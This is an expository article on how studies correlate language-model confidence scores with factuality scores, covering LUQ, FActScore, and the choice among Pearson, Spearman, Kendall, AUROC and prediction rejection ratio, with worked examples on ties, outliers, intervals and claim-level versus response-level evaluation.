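# Correlating language model confidence with factuality scores: what the correlation can and cannot show

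## What is being compared, and how a typical study does it

Large language models write false statements as fluently as true ones. A confidence score is a number assigned to a model's response, or to a single claim in it, that should be higher when the text is more likely to be true. An uncertainty score is the same with the sign reversed. A factuality score is the share of a response's checkable claims that a fact-check finds supported. Researchers who propose a new confidence score for long answers often test it by computing confidence and factuality scores for a few hundred responses and reporting how strongly the two correlate.

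Researchers are interested in this correlation largely because checking facts costs money. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid human annotators about $4 to check each short biography, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Luq*, put the cost of automating the same check at about $1 per 100 sentences. If a confidence score that needs no reference source tracks the result of the check, a developer can use it to decide which answers to withhold or send to a person.

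### From a biography to a factuality score

Whole sentences are too coarse a unit for fact-checking. Min and colleagues found that about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so they split each response into atomic claims (they call them "atomic facts"), short statements that each carry one piece of information. They then labeled each claim by checking it against a source, in their case Wikipedia.

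An appendix to *Luq* includes three biographies of the actor Chadwick Boseman, sampled from Yi-34B-Chat with the same prompt. A table lists eight atomic claims from the second biography, each labeled by hand. The last column shows how many of the other two biographies contain the same claim.

| Atomic claim | Factuality label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Boseman was an American actor | Supported | 2 of 2 |
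| He was born on 29 November 1977 | Not supported | 1 of 2 |
| He was born in Anderson, South Carolina | Supported | 2 of 2 |
| He graduated from Howard University | Supported | 2 of 2 |
| His degree was in fine arts | Supported | 0 of 2 |
| He graduated in 2000 | Supported | 0 of 2 |
| He played T'Challa in *Black Panther* | Supported | 2 of 2 |
| He was an executive producer of *Black Panther* | Not supported | 0 of 2 |

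Six of the eight claims are supported, so the factuality score is 6/8, or 0.75. The claim about Boseman's birth year is false. He was born in 1976, and the year given conflicts with the biography's own statement that he died in August 2020 at 43. The producer claim is unsupported because the film's record does not list him as a producer. Min and colleagues count a claim as unsupported when the source omits it but would mention it if it were true. They also use a third label, "irrelevant", for claims that have nothing to do with the prompt.

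*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the tool, restates the assumptions behind the score: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, the source does not contradict itself, and every claim counts equally. The year of a degree therefore counts as much as the date of birth. The score also measures precision and ignores omissions, so a two-line biography of safe facts can reach 1.0.

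The last column is already a crude confidence score, and its average over the eight claims is 0.56. The false birth date gets 0.5 because another sample repeats the error, while two true claims about the degree get 0 because the other samples leave them out. The score measures how often other samples repeat a claim, and repetition correlates with truth only on average, so the score needs to be tested on many responses.

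### Where confidence scores come from

*Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts the methods into four families, by the signal each one uses.

The oldest confidence signal is the model's token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate a probability. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example that after "Lionel Messi is a", the probability is concentrated on "footballer", while after "John Smith is a", it is spread over many professions. A common score for a whole response is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, exp((1/m) Σ ln pᵢ), where m is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses this score. It takes almost no extra computation, but some commercial interfaces don't provide the probabilities,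 and an unusual choice of words lowers the score just as a doubtful fact does.

Agreement among sampled answers can be measured from the text alone. For short answers, it is the share of n samples for the same question that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), groups samples that mean the same thing and then measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. Both methods require running the model several times for every question.

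A study can also prompt the model for its stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried a variant in which a second model rates the hedging ("probably", "might") in the first model's answer. Across 80 models on a multiple-choice test, these hedging ratings did better than both stated numbers and token probabilities. Stated numbers tend to be too high, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that prompting alone does not reliably fix this.

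The fourth family uses internal states, the activations inside the network as it processes text. Researchers train a small classifier on these activations to predict whether a sentence is true, which requires access to the model's internals and labelled examples. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes a simpler method alongside this one, in which researchers prompt the model to label its own answer "true" or "false" and use the probability of "true" as the score.

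*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) points out that most of these methods were developed on short answers, with one confidence score per response. A 250-word biography usually contains many separate claims.

### LUQ, step by step

Zhang and colleagues built LUQ (Long-text Uncertainty Quantification) for long responses. Earlier agreement methods compared whole responses, which suits a dataset where the average answer is two words long. The biographies in their study averaged between 206 and 307 words, depending on the model. At that length, any two biographies of the same person look alike, so LUQ compares them sentence by sentence.

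For each of 500 people, Zhang and colleagues prompted a model for a short biography, kept the first response, and drew n further samples with the same prompt. They split every response into sentences. A natural language inference classifier, a smaller model trained to judge whether one text entails or contradicts another, then took each sentence s with each of the other responses r′ and produced a raw score for entailment, e, and one for contradiction, c. From these comes the probability that r′ supports s:

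P(entail | s, r′) = exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(c))

A response's similarity to one other response is the average of P over its sentences. Its confidence score, C, is its average similarity to the n other responses. The question's uncertainty score is the average of 1 − C over all n + 1 responses, so three biographies with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give an uncertainty of 0.2. For the actor Jonathan Haagensen, the appendix shows one sample that describes him as a Dane from Copenhagen and two that describe him as a Brazilian from Rio de Janeiro, with birth dates nine years apart. The samples support few of each other's sentences, so the uncertainty is high.

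LUQ's formula drops the classifier's third output, "neutral". When another biography doesn't mention a point, the score therefore depends on the ratio between entailment and contradiction, both of which the classifier rated unlikely. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared this score with the plain entailment probability on atomic claims. The entailment probability separated true claims from false ones better in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tested.

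To measure factuality, Zhang and colleagues ran the automated FActScore on the first response only. They had checked it on 50 passages, where its scores correlated at 0.88 with human ones. The factuality score therefore covers only one of the answers used to compute the uncertainty score. For each model, they then computed two correlation coefficients across the people: Pearson's, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's, which uses only their order. Both run from −1 to 1, and a good uncertainty score should produce strongly negative values.

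| Model | Mean factuality | Mean uncertainty | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.208 | −0.604 | −0.453 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.683 | 0.257 | −0.713 | −0.666 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 0.557 | 0.413 | −0.738 | −0.746 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 0.472 | 0.558 | −0.776 | −0.754 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.432 | 0.617 | −0.851 | −0.813 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.425 | 0.553 | −0.718 | −0.708 |

The abstract reports LUQ's correlation of −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, but the strongest rival method was almost as strong on the same model. That method, a variant of SelfCheckGPT that scores only the first response, reached −0.845 and had the better Spearman coefficient. A version of LUQ that works on atomic claims reached −0.872, but it uses ChatGPT to split the text, as FActScore does, and Zhang and colleagues worry that this makes the comparison unfair. GPT-4 has the weakest correlation. Its biographies cluster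 at high factuality and low uncertainty, and it declined to answer about 13% of the prompts. On a second dataset, which covers 180 diseases, the Pearson coefficients were −0.67 for GPT-3.5 and −0.71 for Yi-34B-Chat.

Manakul and colleagues used this design before 2024. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, drew 20 further samples for each, and had people label all 1,908 sentences as accurate, partly inaccurate or wholly invented. Their best method prompted a language model to judge whether each sample supported each sentence. Its passage scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores, compared with 0.57 for the average of GPT-3's token log-probabilities. The correlations are positive because both sets of scores measured error. Human labels make this a cleaner test than LUQ's, but it covers only one model, which is now long out of date.

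Correlations have been weaker with newer models. Bouchard and colleagues repeated the comparison on five of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with ten extra samples per prompt. The best of their many scores had a Pearson coefficient between 0.60 and 0.74 on biographies, depending on the model, and between 0.37 and 0.62 on questions about science and geography. The score they treat as equivalent to the original LUQ reached only 0.33 to 0.52 on biographies. They also used a different fact-checking model and a different entailment classifier, so the newer models may not fully explain the drop. Even so, −0.85 is not a safe estimate for a current system without a new measurement.

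### Three questions behind one number

Zhang and colleagues say they want questions with lower uncertainty to get answers with higher factuality, a goal that concerns only how the scores are ordered. They treat calibration as a separate line of research and argue that its standards are often unrealistic for long text.

A correlation of −0.85 describes how well confidence ranks outputs by factuality. A reader may also want to know whether the level of confidence matches the share of outputs that are true, and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. Medical statisticians have long treated these as three separate questions, and *Beyond AUC*, a review of prediction models in cancer care, recommends assessing each one separately.

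The first question is how well a confidence score ranks true claims above false ones, whatever its numerical level. This is called discrimination. If two true claims score 0.99 and 0.98 and two false ones score 0.97 and 0.96, discrimination is perfect, although anyone who read the scores as probabilities would be badly misled. For whole responses, where the outcome is itself a score, discrimination is judged on pairs, and the response with higher confidence should also have higher factuality.

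The second question is about calibration, which means that confidence matches the fraction of claims that are true. For example, 80% of the claims given confidence 0.8 should be true. If 70 of 100 claims are true and every claim gets 0.7, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help distinguish true claims from false ones.

In practice, good ranking and good calibration don't always occur together. The medical paper *Calibration* describes an algorithm that discriminates well but overestimates every patient's risk. Bouchard and colleagues judged their best scores useful for ranking and filtering but too poorly calibrated to serve as probabilities. Tao and colleagues found well-calibrated language models whose scores did not rank well.

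*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) explains that a ranking can use any real-valued score, while calibration needs a value between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. LUQ's score lies in that range, so readers may take it for a probability. In the table above, one minus the mean uncertainty is within about six points of the mean factuality for all six models. This does not show that the score is calibrated, because both figures are averages over hundreds of people, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average.

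Whether a confidence score is good enough depends on what it will be used for. An editor with time to check 100 claims needs the scores only to rank the claims, so that the most doubtful can be checked first. A publisher who wants to print every claim above 0.95 unchecked also needs the values themselves to be accurate, and has to consider how much harm an error would do. Zhang and colleagues tested a use that needs only the ranking, in which each model refused the 15% of questions with the highest uncertainty. Mean factuality rose from 68.3% to 75.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 43.2% to 49.5% for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini had the strongest correlation of the six models, but about half the claims in its average biography still lacked support after the filter.

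## Choosing the statistic: Pearson, Spearman, Kendall or AUROC

Zhang and colleagues reported both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients, which for GPT-4 were −0.60 and −0.45. Kendall's coefficient and AUROC, like Spearman's, depend only on the order of the values, but they are calculated by comparing items in pairs. The choice among the four can change how good a confidence score looks, and sometimes which of two scores looks better.

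Six invented responses are enough to show this.

| Response | Factuality | Confidence | Rank by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 2 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.75 | 5 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.70 | 4 |
| F | 0.90 | 0.90 | 6 |

The confidence score makes two mistakes of order: it puts A above B and D above E.

### The three correlation coefficients

For n responses with confidence scores xᵢ and factuality scores yᵢ, whose means are x̄ and ȳ, Pearson's coefficient is

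r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

The numerator is large when responses with above-average confidence also have above-average factuality, and the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. For the six responses, r is 0.165 / 0.177, or 0.93. Multiplying every confidence score by the same positive number, or adding a constant to every score, doesn't change r, so r can't be used to tell whether the scores are too high or too low.

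Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. When no two values are equal, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a response's two ranks. Four of the six responses are one place out, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. It measures how consistently factuality rises with confidence, whatever the shape of the rise.

For Kendall's coefficient, one takes every possible pair of responses and checks whether the one with higher confidence also has higher factuality. With C pairs in agreement, D in disagreement and no ties,

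τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's coefficient, τ, is the easiest of the three to interpret. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* explains that it is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a value of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree. Six responses make 15 pairs, of which confidence and factuality rank 13 in the same order and 2 in the opposite order, so τ is 11/15, or 0.73. Kendall's coefficient also tends to be closer to zero than Spearman's on the same data, so a study that reports a Kendall coefficient of 0.73 has not necessarily found a weaker relationship than one that reports a Spearman coefficient of 0.89.

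Spearman and Kendall stay the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores. Token probabilities give a realistic case. For answers that are all ten tokens long, the product of the token probabilities equals their geometric mean raised to the tenth power, so the two scores rank the answers identically. If the six confidence scores above were geometric means, switching to the product would cut Pearson from 0.93 to 0.73, with Spearman and Kendall unmoved. (With answers of different lengths, the order could change too.)

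### AUROC and two-valued labels

A single claim has no factuality score between 0 and 1, only a label: true or false. AUROC suits this case. It takes every pair made of one true and one false claim and gives the share in which the true claim has higher confidence:

AUROC = (W + ½T) / (n₁ · n₀)

Here W is the number of such pairs in the right order, T is the number with tied confidence, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of true and false claims. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Of the eight claims about Chadwick Boseman in the previous section, six were true and two were false, which makes 12 pairs. Agreement with the other samples was higher for the true claim in eight pairs, tied in two and lower in two, so the AUROC was 9/12, or 0.75.

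Like Spearman and Kendall, AUROC does not change under any order-preserving transformation of the confidence score. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason for using rank statistics, because there are no grounds to assume that the risk of error increases linearly with an uncertainty score. They name AUROC as the most common choice.

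To use AUROC on whole responses, a researcher has to pick a cutoff above which a response counts as "factual". With a cutoff of 0.65, responses D, E and F are factual, all three have higher confidence than A, B and C, and AUROC is 1.00. Neither of the two mistakes in the ranking affects this score, because each involves two responses on the same side of the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.75, D and E fall on opposite sides, one of the eight pairs is wrong, and AUROC is 0.875. With a cutoff of 0.45, AUROC is 0.80. A researcher who tried all three cutoffs and reported only the best result would report a perfect score for an imperfect ranking. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed the effect of such choices on short-answer questions. A simple confidence score, the log-probability of the least likely token, ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases under their reference labels, but in 50% of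 cases when they picked the labelling rule and settings most favourable to it.

Nothing prevents a researcher from computing Pearson's coefficient with labels of 0 and 1. It then reduces to

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) · √(p(1 − p))

where M₁ and M₀ are the mean confidence of true and false claims, s is the standard deviation of confidence over all claims, and p is the base rate, the share of claims that are true. The trouble is the last factor. Suppose that true claims have a mean confidence of 0.8 and false claims 0.6, each with a normal spread and a standard deviation of 0.1. When half the claims are true, r is 0.71. When 90% are true, it is 0.51, and at 95% it is 0.40. The confidence score separates true from false equally well in all three test sets, and AUROC is 0.92 throughout. A Pearson coefficient on claim labels is therefore hard to compare across models that differ in accuracy, and I see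 little reason to prefer it to AUROC there.

### The prediction rejection ratio

Many recent studies also use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much average quality rises as a system withholds its least confident answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses PRR as its main measure.

In the six-response example, the average factuality is 0.65. Withholding responses one at a time, lowest confidence first, raises the average of the remainder to 0.68, 0.75, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90. A perfect ranking would give 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and withholding at random would leave the average at 0.65 in expectation. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a software library for testing uncertainty scores, defines PRR as the area between the score's curve and the random curve, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the random curve. Approximating each area by the sum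 of the gains over 0.65 gives a PRR of 0.68 / 0.75, or about 0.91.

PRR accepts graded factuality scores without a cutoff and penalizes ranking mistakes more when the scores are further apart. Confusing a response at 0.40 with one at 0.90 does much more harm than confusing it with one at 0.50. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) computes PRR over only the first half of the rejections, on the grounds that few real systems could withhold more than that. On the six responses, this raises the ratio to 0.93, so PRR values from two studies are comparable only if both stopped rejecting responses at the same point.

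A confidence measure with a good AUROC may still be of little use for filtering out wrong answers. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, compared evaluation measures on a smaller language model that classified sentences as simple or complex in five languages. AUROC ranked the uncertainty methods in a fairly similar order to a normalised rejection measure much like PRR (Kendall 0.57 to 0.80), but its ranking agreed poorly with the one based on the model's performance after withholding the least confident 5% of sentences (0.01 to 0.34). The results may differ for long-form answers, since this was a classification task. Still, a developer who can withhold only one answer in twenty should measure the gain at that rate.

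### One extreme response

A single extreme point can greatly change Pearson's coefficient. For four responses with factuality 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 and confidence 0.84, 0.80, 0.86 and 0.82, Pearson, Spearman and Kendall are all zero. Adding a fifth response with factuality and confidence both at 0.10 raises Pearson to 0.995, Spearman to 0.5 and Kendall to 0.4.

| | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
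|---|---|---|---|
| Four responses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the fifth response | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The confidence score still cannot order the four good responses and only separates the terrible one from them. Rank statistics limit the effect of that outlier because it can rank no lower than last, however bad it is, but they still rise considerably in so small a set.

A single point like this matters less among several hundred biographies, but a cluster of such points can have the same effect, and refusals are the obvious source. Zhang and colleagues define penalised scores that give a refusal a factuality of 0 and an uncertainty of 1, which puts every refusal in the same corner of the plot. Suppose 13% of responses are refusals scored this way, and the rest have mean factuality 0.81 and mean uncertainty 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.12 on each score and no correlation between the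 two. Over all responses, Pearson's coefficient would be about −0.85 and Spearman's about −0.34, even though the two scores are uncorrelated among the answers the model did give. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by computing their correlations on the original scores. A reader of any similar study should check how it handled refusals before looking at the coefficient.

Rank statistics also have a drawback: they fall whenever neighbouring responses are swapped, even if the two are nearly equal in quality. In the six-response example, the swapped responses differ by only 0.10 in factuality and 0.05 in confidence, so Pearson stays at 0.93 while Kendall drops to 0.73. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) reports that the organisers of an annual contest for machine translation metrics moved to Pearson in 2014 for this reason when comparing whole systems, many of which had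 almost identical scores. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that they have since turned towards counting correctly ordered pairs.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting both Pearson and Kendall when a straight-line relationship and the right order both matter. A scatter plot is easy to add and would show the outlier and the cluster of refusals.

### When the statistic picks the winner

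On Gemini 1.0 Pro and Tulu-2-70B, either LUQ or SelfCheckNLI (the SelfCheckGPT variant from the previous section) ranks first, depending on whether Pearson or Spearman correlation is used. A more negative correlation is better.

| Model | Method | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | LUQ | **−0.851** | −0.813 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | SelfCheckNLI | −0.845 | **−0.824** |
| Tulu-2-70B | LUQ | **−0.776** | −0.754 |
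| Tulu-2-70B | SelfCheckNLI | −0.756 | **−0.769** |

Second place on GPT-3.5 also depends on the statistic. A method that compares the wording of the samples has a Pearson correlation of −0.678, stronger than SelfCheckNLI's −0.651, but its Spearman correlation is −0.524, much weaker than SelfCheckNLI's −0.611. A few extreme biographies could produce a gap that wide between the method's two coefficients, but so could a curved relationship.

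Such reversals are common elsewhere. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) ranked 32 automatic metrics of text quality by their correlation with human ratings, using 12 measures that each combined one of three coefficients with one of four ways of grouping the data. On the summarisation dataset they examined first, no two measures ranked the metrics the same way, and the other datasets gave similar results.

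They also tested how well each coefficient distinguishes between two metrics, using the average p-value over all pairs of metrics, where lower is better. With one coefficient per system, computed across inputs as in LUQ's design, the averages were 0.168 for Pearson, 0.180 for Spearman and 0.192 for Kendall. Pearson also gave the most stable rankings when they split the data in half. Its lead is small and was measured on quality metrics rather than confidence scores, but it suggests that Pearson doesn't deserve its reputation as the crude option when outliers are under control. The choice of coefficient matters less than whether the researcher names the main statistic before seeing the results.

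### Ties

Two responses with the same confidence score cannot be ranked, and some kinds of confidence score produce many ties. If the score is the number of ten other samples that agree with the response, it can take only eleven values. Models that have to state a number also tend to reuse a few values. Deutsch and colleagues found that when GPT-4 rated translations, between 47% and 70% of pairs had tied scores, depending on the language. For COMET-22, a metric that outputs a continuous number, the figure was at most 1.3%. Those were quality ratings, but there is no obvious reason to expect fewer ties in stated confidence.

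Spearman's coefficient handles ties by giving tied items their average rank, after which one has to use Pearson's formula on the ranks, because the shortcut with d² is no longer exact. For Kendall, the usual remedy is the variant called tau-b:

τ_b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + Tₓ)(C + D + T_y) )

Tₓ is the number of pairs tied only on confidence, and T_y is the number tied only on factuality. The adjustment lets the coefficient get closer to 1 when there are ties, but it also has an odd side effect. Suppose we make the confidence scores in the six-response example coarser, first by dropping the second decimal and then by keeping only "low" (A, B, C) and "high" (D, E, F).

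| Confidence score | Pairs right | Pairs wrong | Pairs tied | Tau-b | Share of all pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| One decimal | 13 | 0 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Low or high | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dropping a decimal place turns both mistakes into ties, which raises tau-b from 0.73 to 0.93 though the score contains no new information. Even the two-valued score has a higher tau-b than the original, though it cannot order responses within each half.

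Ties in factuality cause a similar problem, and they become more frequent as models improve and more responses reach a perfect 1.0. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six items whose true scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the last two items, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives all six items different scores in ascending order, so it misses all six tied pairs. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second. Deutsch and colleagues propose using the share of all pairs that a metric gets right, including correctly predicted ties, which is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second. They also treat sufficiently close scores as equal, because continuous scores almost never tie and the comparison would otherwise be unfair to them.

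If a model states 0.9 for every response, the correlation coefficients are undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, while AUROC is 0.5. Undefined coefficients matter when a study averages coefficients across groups, because software often drops the undefined groups without notice. Deutsch and colleagues showed that rounding a metric's scores into a few buckets could raise its average correlation considerably, because the hardest groups dropped out.

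The number of samples also affects the comparison. Gao and colleagues averaged between one and ten ratings from the same language model and found that Pearson and Spearman correlations with human ratings increased as the averages became finer, while Kendall correlations hardly changed. A confidence score built from 20 samples may therefore beat one built from five partly because it can take more values. A fair test uses the same number of samples for both methods.

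### How certain is the coefficient?

A coefficient from a few dozen responses is a rough estimate. The standard way to put an interval on Pearson's r is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that the sampling error is close to normal:

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.60 and n = 50, Fisher's z is 0.693 and its standard error is 0.146. Going 1.96 standard errors each way gives 0.407 and 0.979, which convert back to a 95% interval for r of 0.39 to 0.75. With 200 responses the interval is 0.50 to 0.68, and with 500 it is 0.54 to 0.65. It is therefore hard to distinguish a mediocre confidence score from a good one in a pilot study with 50 responses.

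The formula assumes that the items are independent, but claims from the same response are not. It also assumes roughly normal data, so it doesn't suit factuality scores that cluster near 1.0. A bootstrap doesn't assume normality. The researcher draws n responses at random from the test set, with replacement, computes the coefficient on them, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting coefficients. The same method works for Spearman, Kendall, AUROC and PRR. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) recommends resampling for summarisation metrics because the assumptions of the standard formulas fail there, and notes that the field had no standard practice for reporting intervals.

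To compare two confidence scores on the same responses, checking whether their intervals overlap is too crude. Both methods face the same easy and hard questions, so their coefficients rise and fall together from one draw to the next. A paired bootstrap takes this into account:

1. Draw n responses with replacement, keeping each response's factuality score and both confidence scores together.
2. Compute the coefficient for each method on this draw and subtract one from the other.
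3. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

If that interval includes zero, the test has not shown that either method is better. Gao and colleagues instead use a permutation test. They randomly swap the two methods' scores item by item and count how often the resulting gap exceeds the observed one. If the methods use different scales, the scores need standardising before the swap.

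On Gemini 1.0 Pro, LUQ's Pearson correlation with factuality was stronger than SelfCheckNLI's by 0.006, based on roughly 494 answered prompts. If the two methods' scores correlate at 0.95 with each other, which is plausible since both check sentences against other samples, that lead is less than one standard error by the textbook formula for comparing two correlations that share a variable. If they correlate at 0.99, it is closer to two standard errors. We can't calculate their correlation without the raw scores, so I would treat the two methods as tied on that model.

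### What counts as "strong"

Papers often describe coefficients in words, without a common standard. Zhang and colleagues call an absolute value from 0.7 to 0.9 strong, from 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and from 0.3 to 0.5 weak. On that scale, LUQ's result for GPT-4 is moderate by Pearson and weak by Spearman.

Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, use a far more generous scale, on which "strong" starts at 0.30 for Kendall and 0.43 for Spearman. They compared their automatic factuality metric for story summaries with human judgements on two datasets, and describe the Kendall coefficients of 0.31 and 0.33 as strong. Without ties, a Kendall value of 0.33 means that the metric orders about two pairs in three the same way as the human judgements, where guessing would get one in two.

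Kendall's values are usually lower, which explains part of the gap between the two scales but not all of it. For normally distributed data, a Kendall value of 0.30 corresponds to a Pearson value of about 0.45, which is far below 0.7 and a correlation Zhang and colleagues would still call weak.

Medicine and the social sciences have the same problem. *User's guide to correlation coefficients* (Akoglu, 2018) compares three published scales for describing the strength of a correlation. A coefficient of 0.7 is "strong" on the psychology scale, "very strong" on the political science scale and "moderate" on the medical scale. Such scales partly reflect what researchers in each field usually see. *Concurrent and Convergent Validity of the Simple Lifestyle Indicator Questionnaire* cites a 2003 review in which only a third of published coefficients exceeded 0.3. By that standard, almost every result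 in the LUQ study would be unusually strong.

Akoglu also warns against treating statistical significance as a measure of strength. In his blood pressure data, a correlation of 0.31 has a p-value below 0.0001, so the relationship is weak but almost certainly exists. Reporting the coefficient with its interval, the number of responses and the result of a simple baseline on the same data is more informative than describing the correlation with an adjective such as "weak" or "strong".

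| Question | Statistic | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does factuality rise in a straight line with confidence? | Pearson | Outliers and refusals, on a scatter plot |
| Do more confident responses tend to be more factual, whatever the shape of the curve? | Spearman | Average ranks for ties |
| How many pairs of responses does the score put in the right order? | Kendall's tau-b | Share of tied pairs, and accuracy over all pairs |
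| Does the score put true claims above false ones? | AUROC | For whole responses, a cutoff fixed in advance |
| How much does average factuality rise when a system withholds doubtful answers? | Prediction rejection ratio | The share of answers withheld |
| Does one confidence score beat another on the same responses? | Difference in the chosen statistic, with a paired bootstrap | Whether the interval includes zero |

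## Choosing the unit: claims, responses or whole models

A coefficient also depends on what counts as one data point. Zhang and colleagues used one point per biography. A study could instead use one point per claim, or average each model's scores and use one point per model. A confidence score can do well on one of these tests and fail another, because each measures something different.

| Data points | Question | Decision it informs |
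|---|---|---|
| Claims from all responses together | Are claims with higher confidence more often true across the whole test set? | Which claims in a mixed queue to check first |
| Claims within one response | Does the score separate the false claims in an answer from the true ones? | Which sentence to mark as doubtful |
| Responses | Do responses with higher confidence have higher factuality? | Which answers to withhold |
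| Models | Do models with higher average confidence make fewer errors on average? | Whether average confidence can replace fact-checking when comparing models |

### Pooled and within-response AUROC

Suppose a model writes two responses of 100 claims each. Every claim in response A has confidence 0.9, and 90 are true. Every claim in response B has confidence 0.4, and 40 are true. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help find the false claims in either response.

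A pooled AUROC puts all 200 claims together. There are 130 true claims and 70 false ones, which makes 9,100 pairs.

| Pairs of one true and one false claim | Number | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the same response (tied) | 3,300 | 1,650 |
| True claim from A, false claim from B | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| True claim from B, false claim from A | 400 | 0 |
| All pairs | 9,100 | 7,050 |

The pooled AUROC is 7,050 / 9,100, or 0.77. The AUROC within each response is 0.50, the same as guessing.

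In about a third of the pairs in this example, both claims come from the same response. The share is much smaller in a real test set. With k responses of equal length, it is at most 1/k, so with 500 biographies at least 99.8% of the pairs compare claims about two different people. A high pooled AUROC may therefore mean that the score identifies individual errors, or only that the score is lower for obscure people than for famous ones.

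The opposite can happen too. Suppose the true claims in A have confidence 0.50 and the false ones 0.45, while the true claims in B have 0.90 and the false ones 0.80. The AUROC is now 1.00 within each response but 0.41 when the claims are pooled, because the less accurate response has higher confidence.

Software that underlines doubtful sentences in an answer needs a good within-response AUROC, and so does software that deletes low-confidence claims and rewrites the answer from the rest. Bouchard and colleagues call the second method uncertainty-aware decoding. When they removed the less confident half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. If one cutoff applies to all responses, some of this gain may come from deleting most or all of the claims in the worst responses. In the two-response example, deleting every claim with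 a confidence of 0.4 raises the share of true claims from 65% to 90%, but it does so by deleting the whole of response B. Bouchard and colleagues report one claim-level AUROC per model and dataset and no within-response AUROC, so it is hard to say how much of their gain comes from finding errors within a biography.

A researcher gets a within-response figure by computing AUROC for each response and averaging the results. A response whose claims are all true or all false has no true-false pairs to compare, so it is excluded. As models improve, more responses are excluded because they contain no errors, and the average increasingly describes the model's worse answers. A study should therefore report how many responses remain. The AUROC for each remaining response is also noisy, since a response with nine true claims and one false claim has only nine pairs.

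### SALT: ranking errors inside a long answer

With so few pairs per response, one wrong factuality label can change the result a lot. Amit and colleagues avoided this risk with SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), a benchmark they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. A program generates each SALT problem and its only correct answer, so neither a person nor a fact-checking model has to judge the output.

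The main analysis covers six tasks and more than 50,000 units of output:

- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, in which each entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of another
- predicting what a Python function will return
- working out truth values from logical formulas
- writing the complementary letters for a DNA sequence
- listing, in order, every word in a passage that belongs to a category such as animals

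Amit and colleagues score the answers at two sizes of unit. An "atom" is the smallest meaningful piece, such as one matrix entry, and a "line" is a larger group, such as a row. An atom counts as correct only if it exactly matches the atom at the same position in the correct answer. They call the pooled figure "macro-AUROC" and the within-response figure "micro-AUROC". (In much of the literature on classifiers, "micro" refers to pooling, so it is worth checking which meaning a paper uses.)

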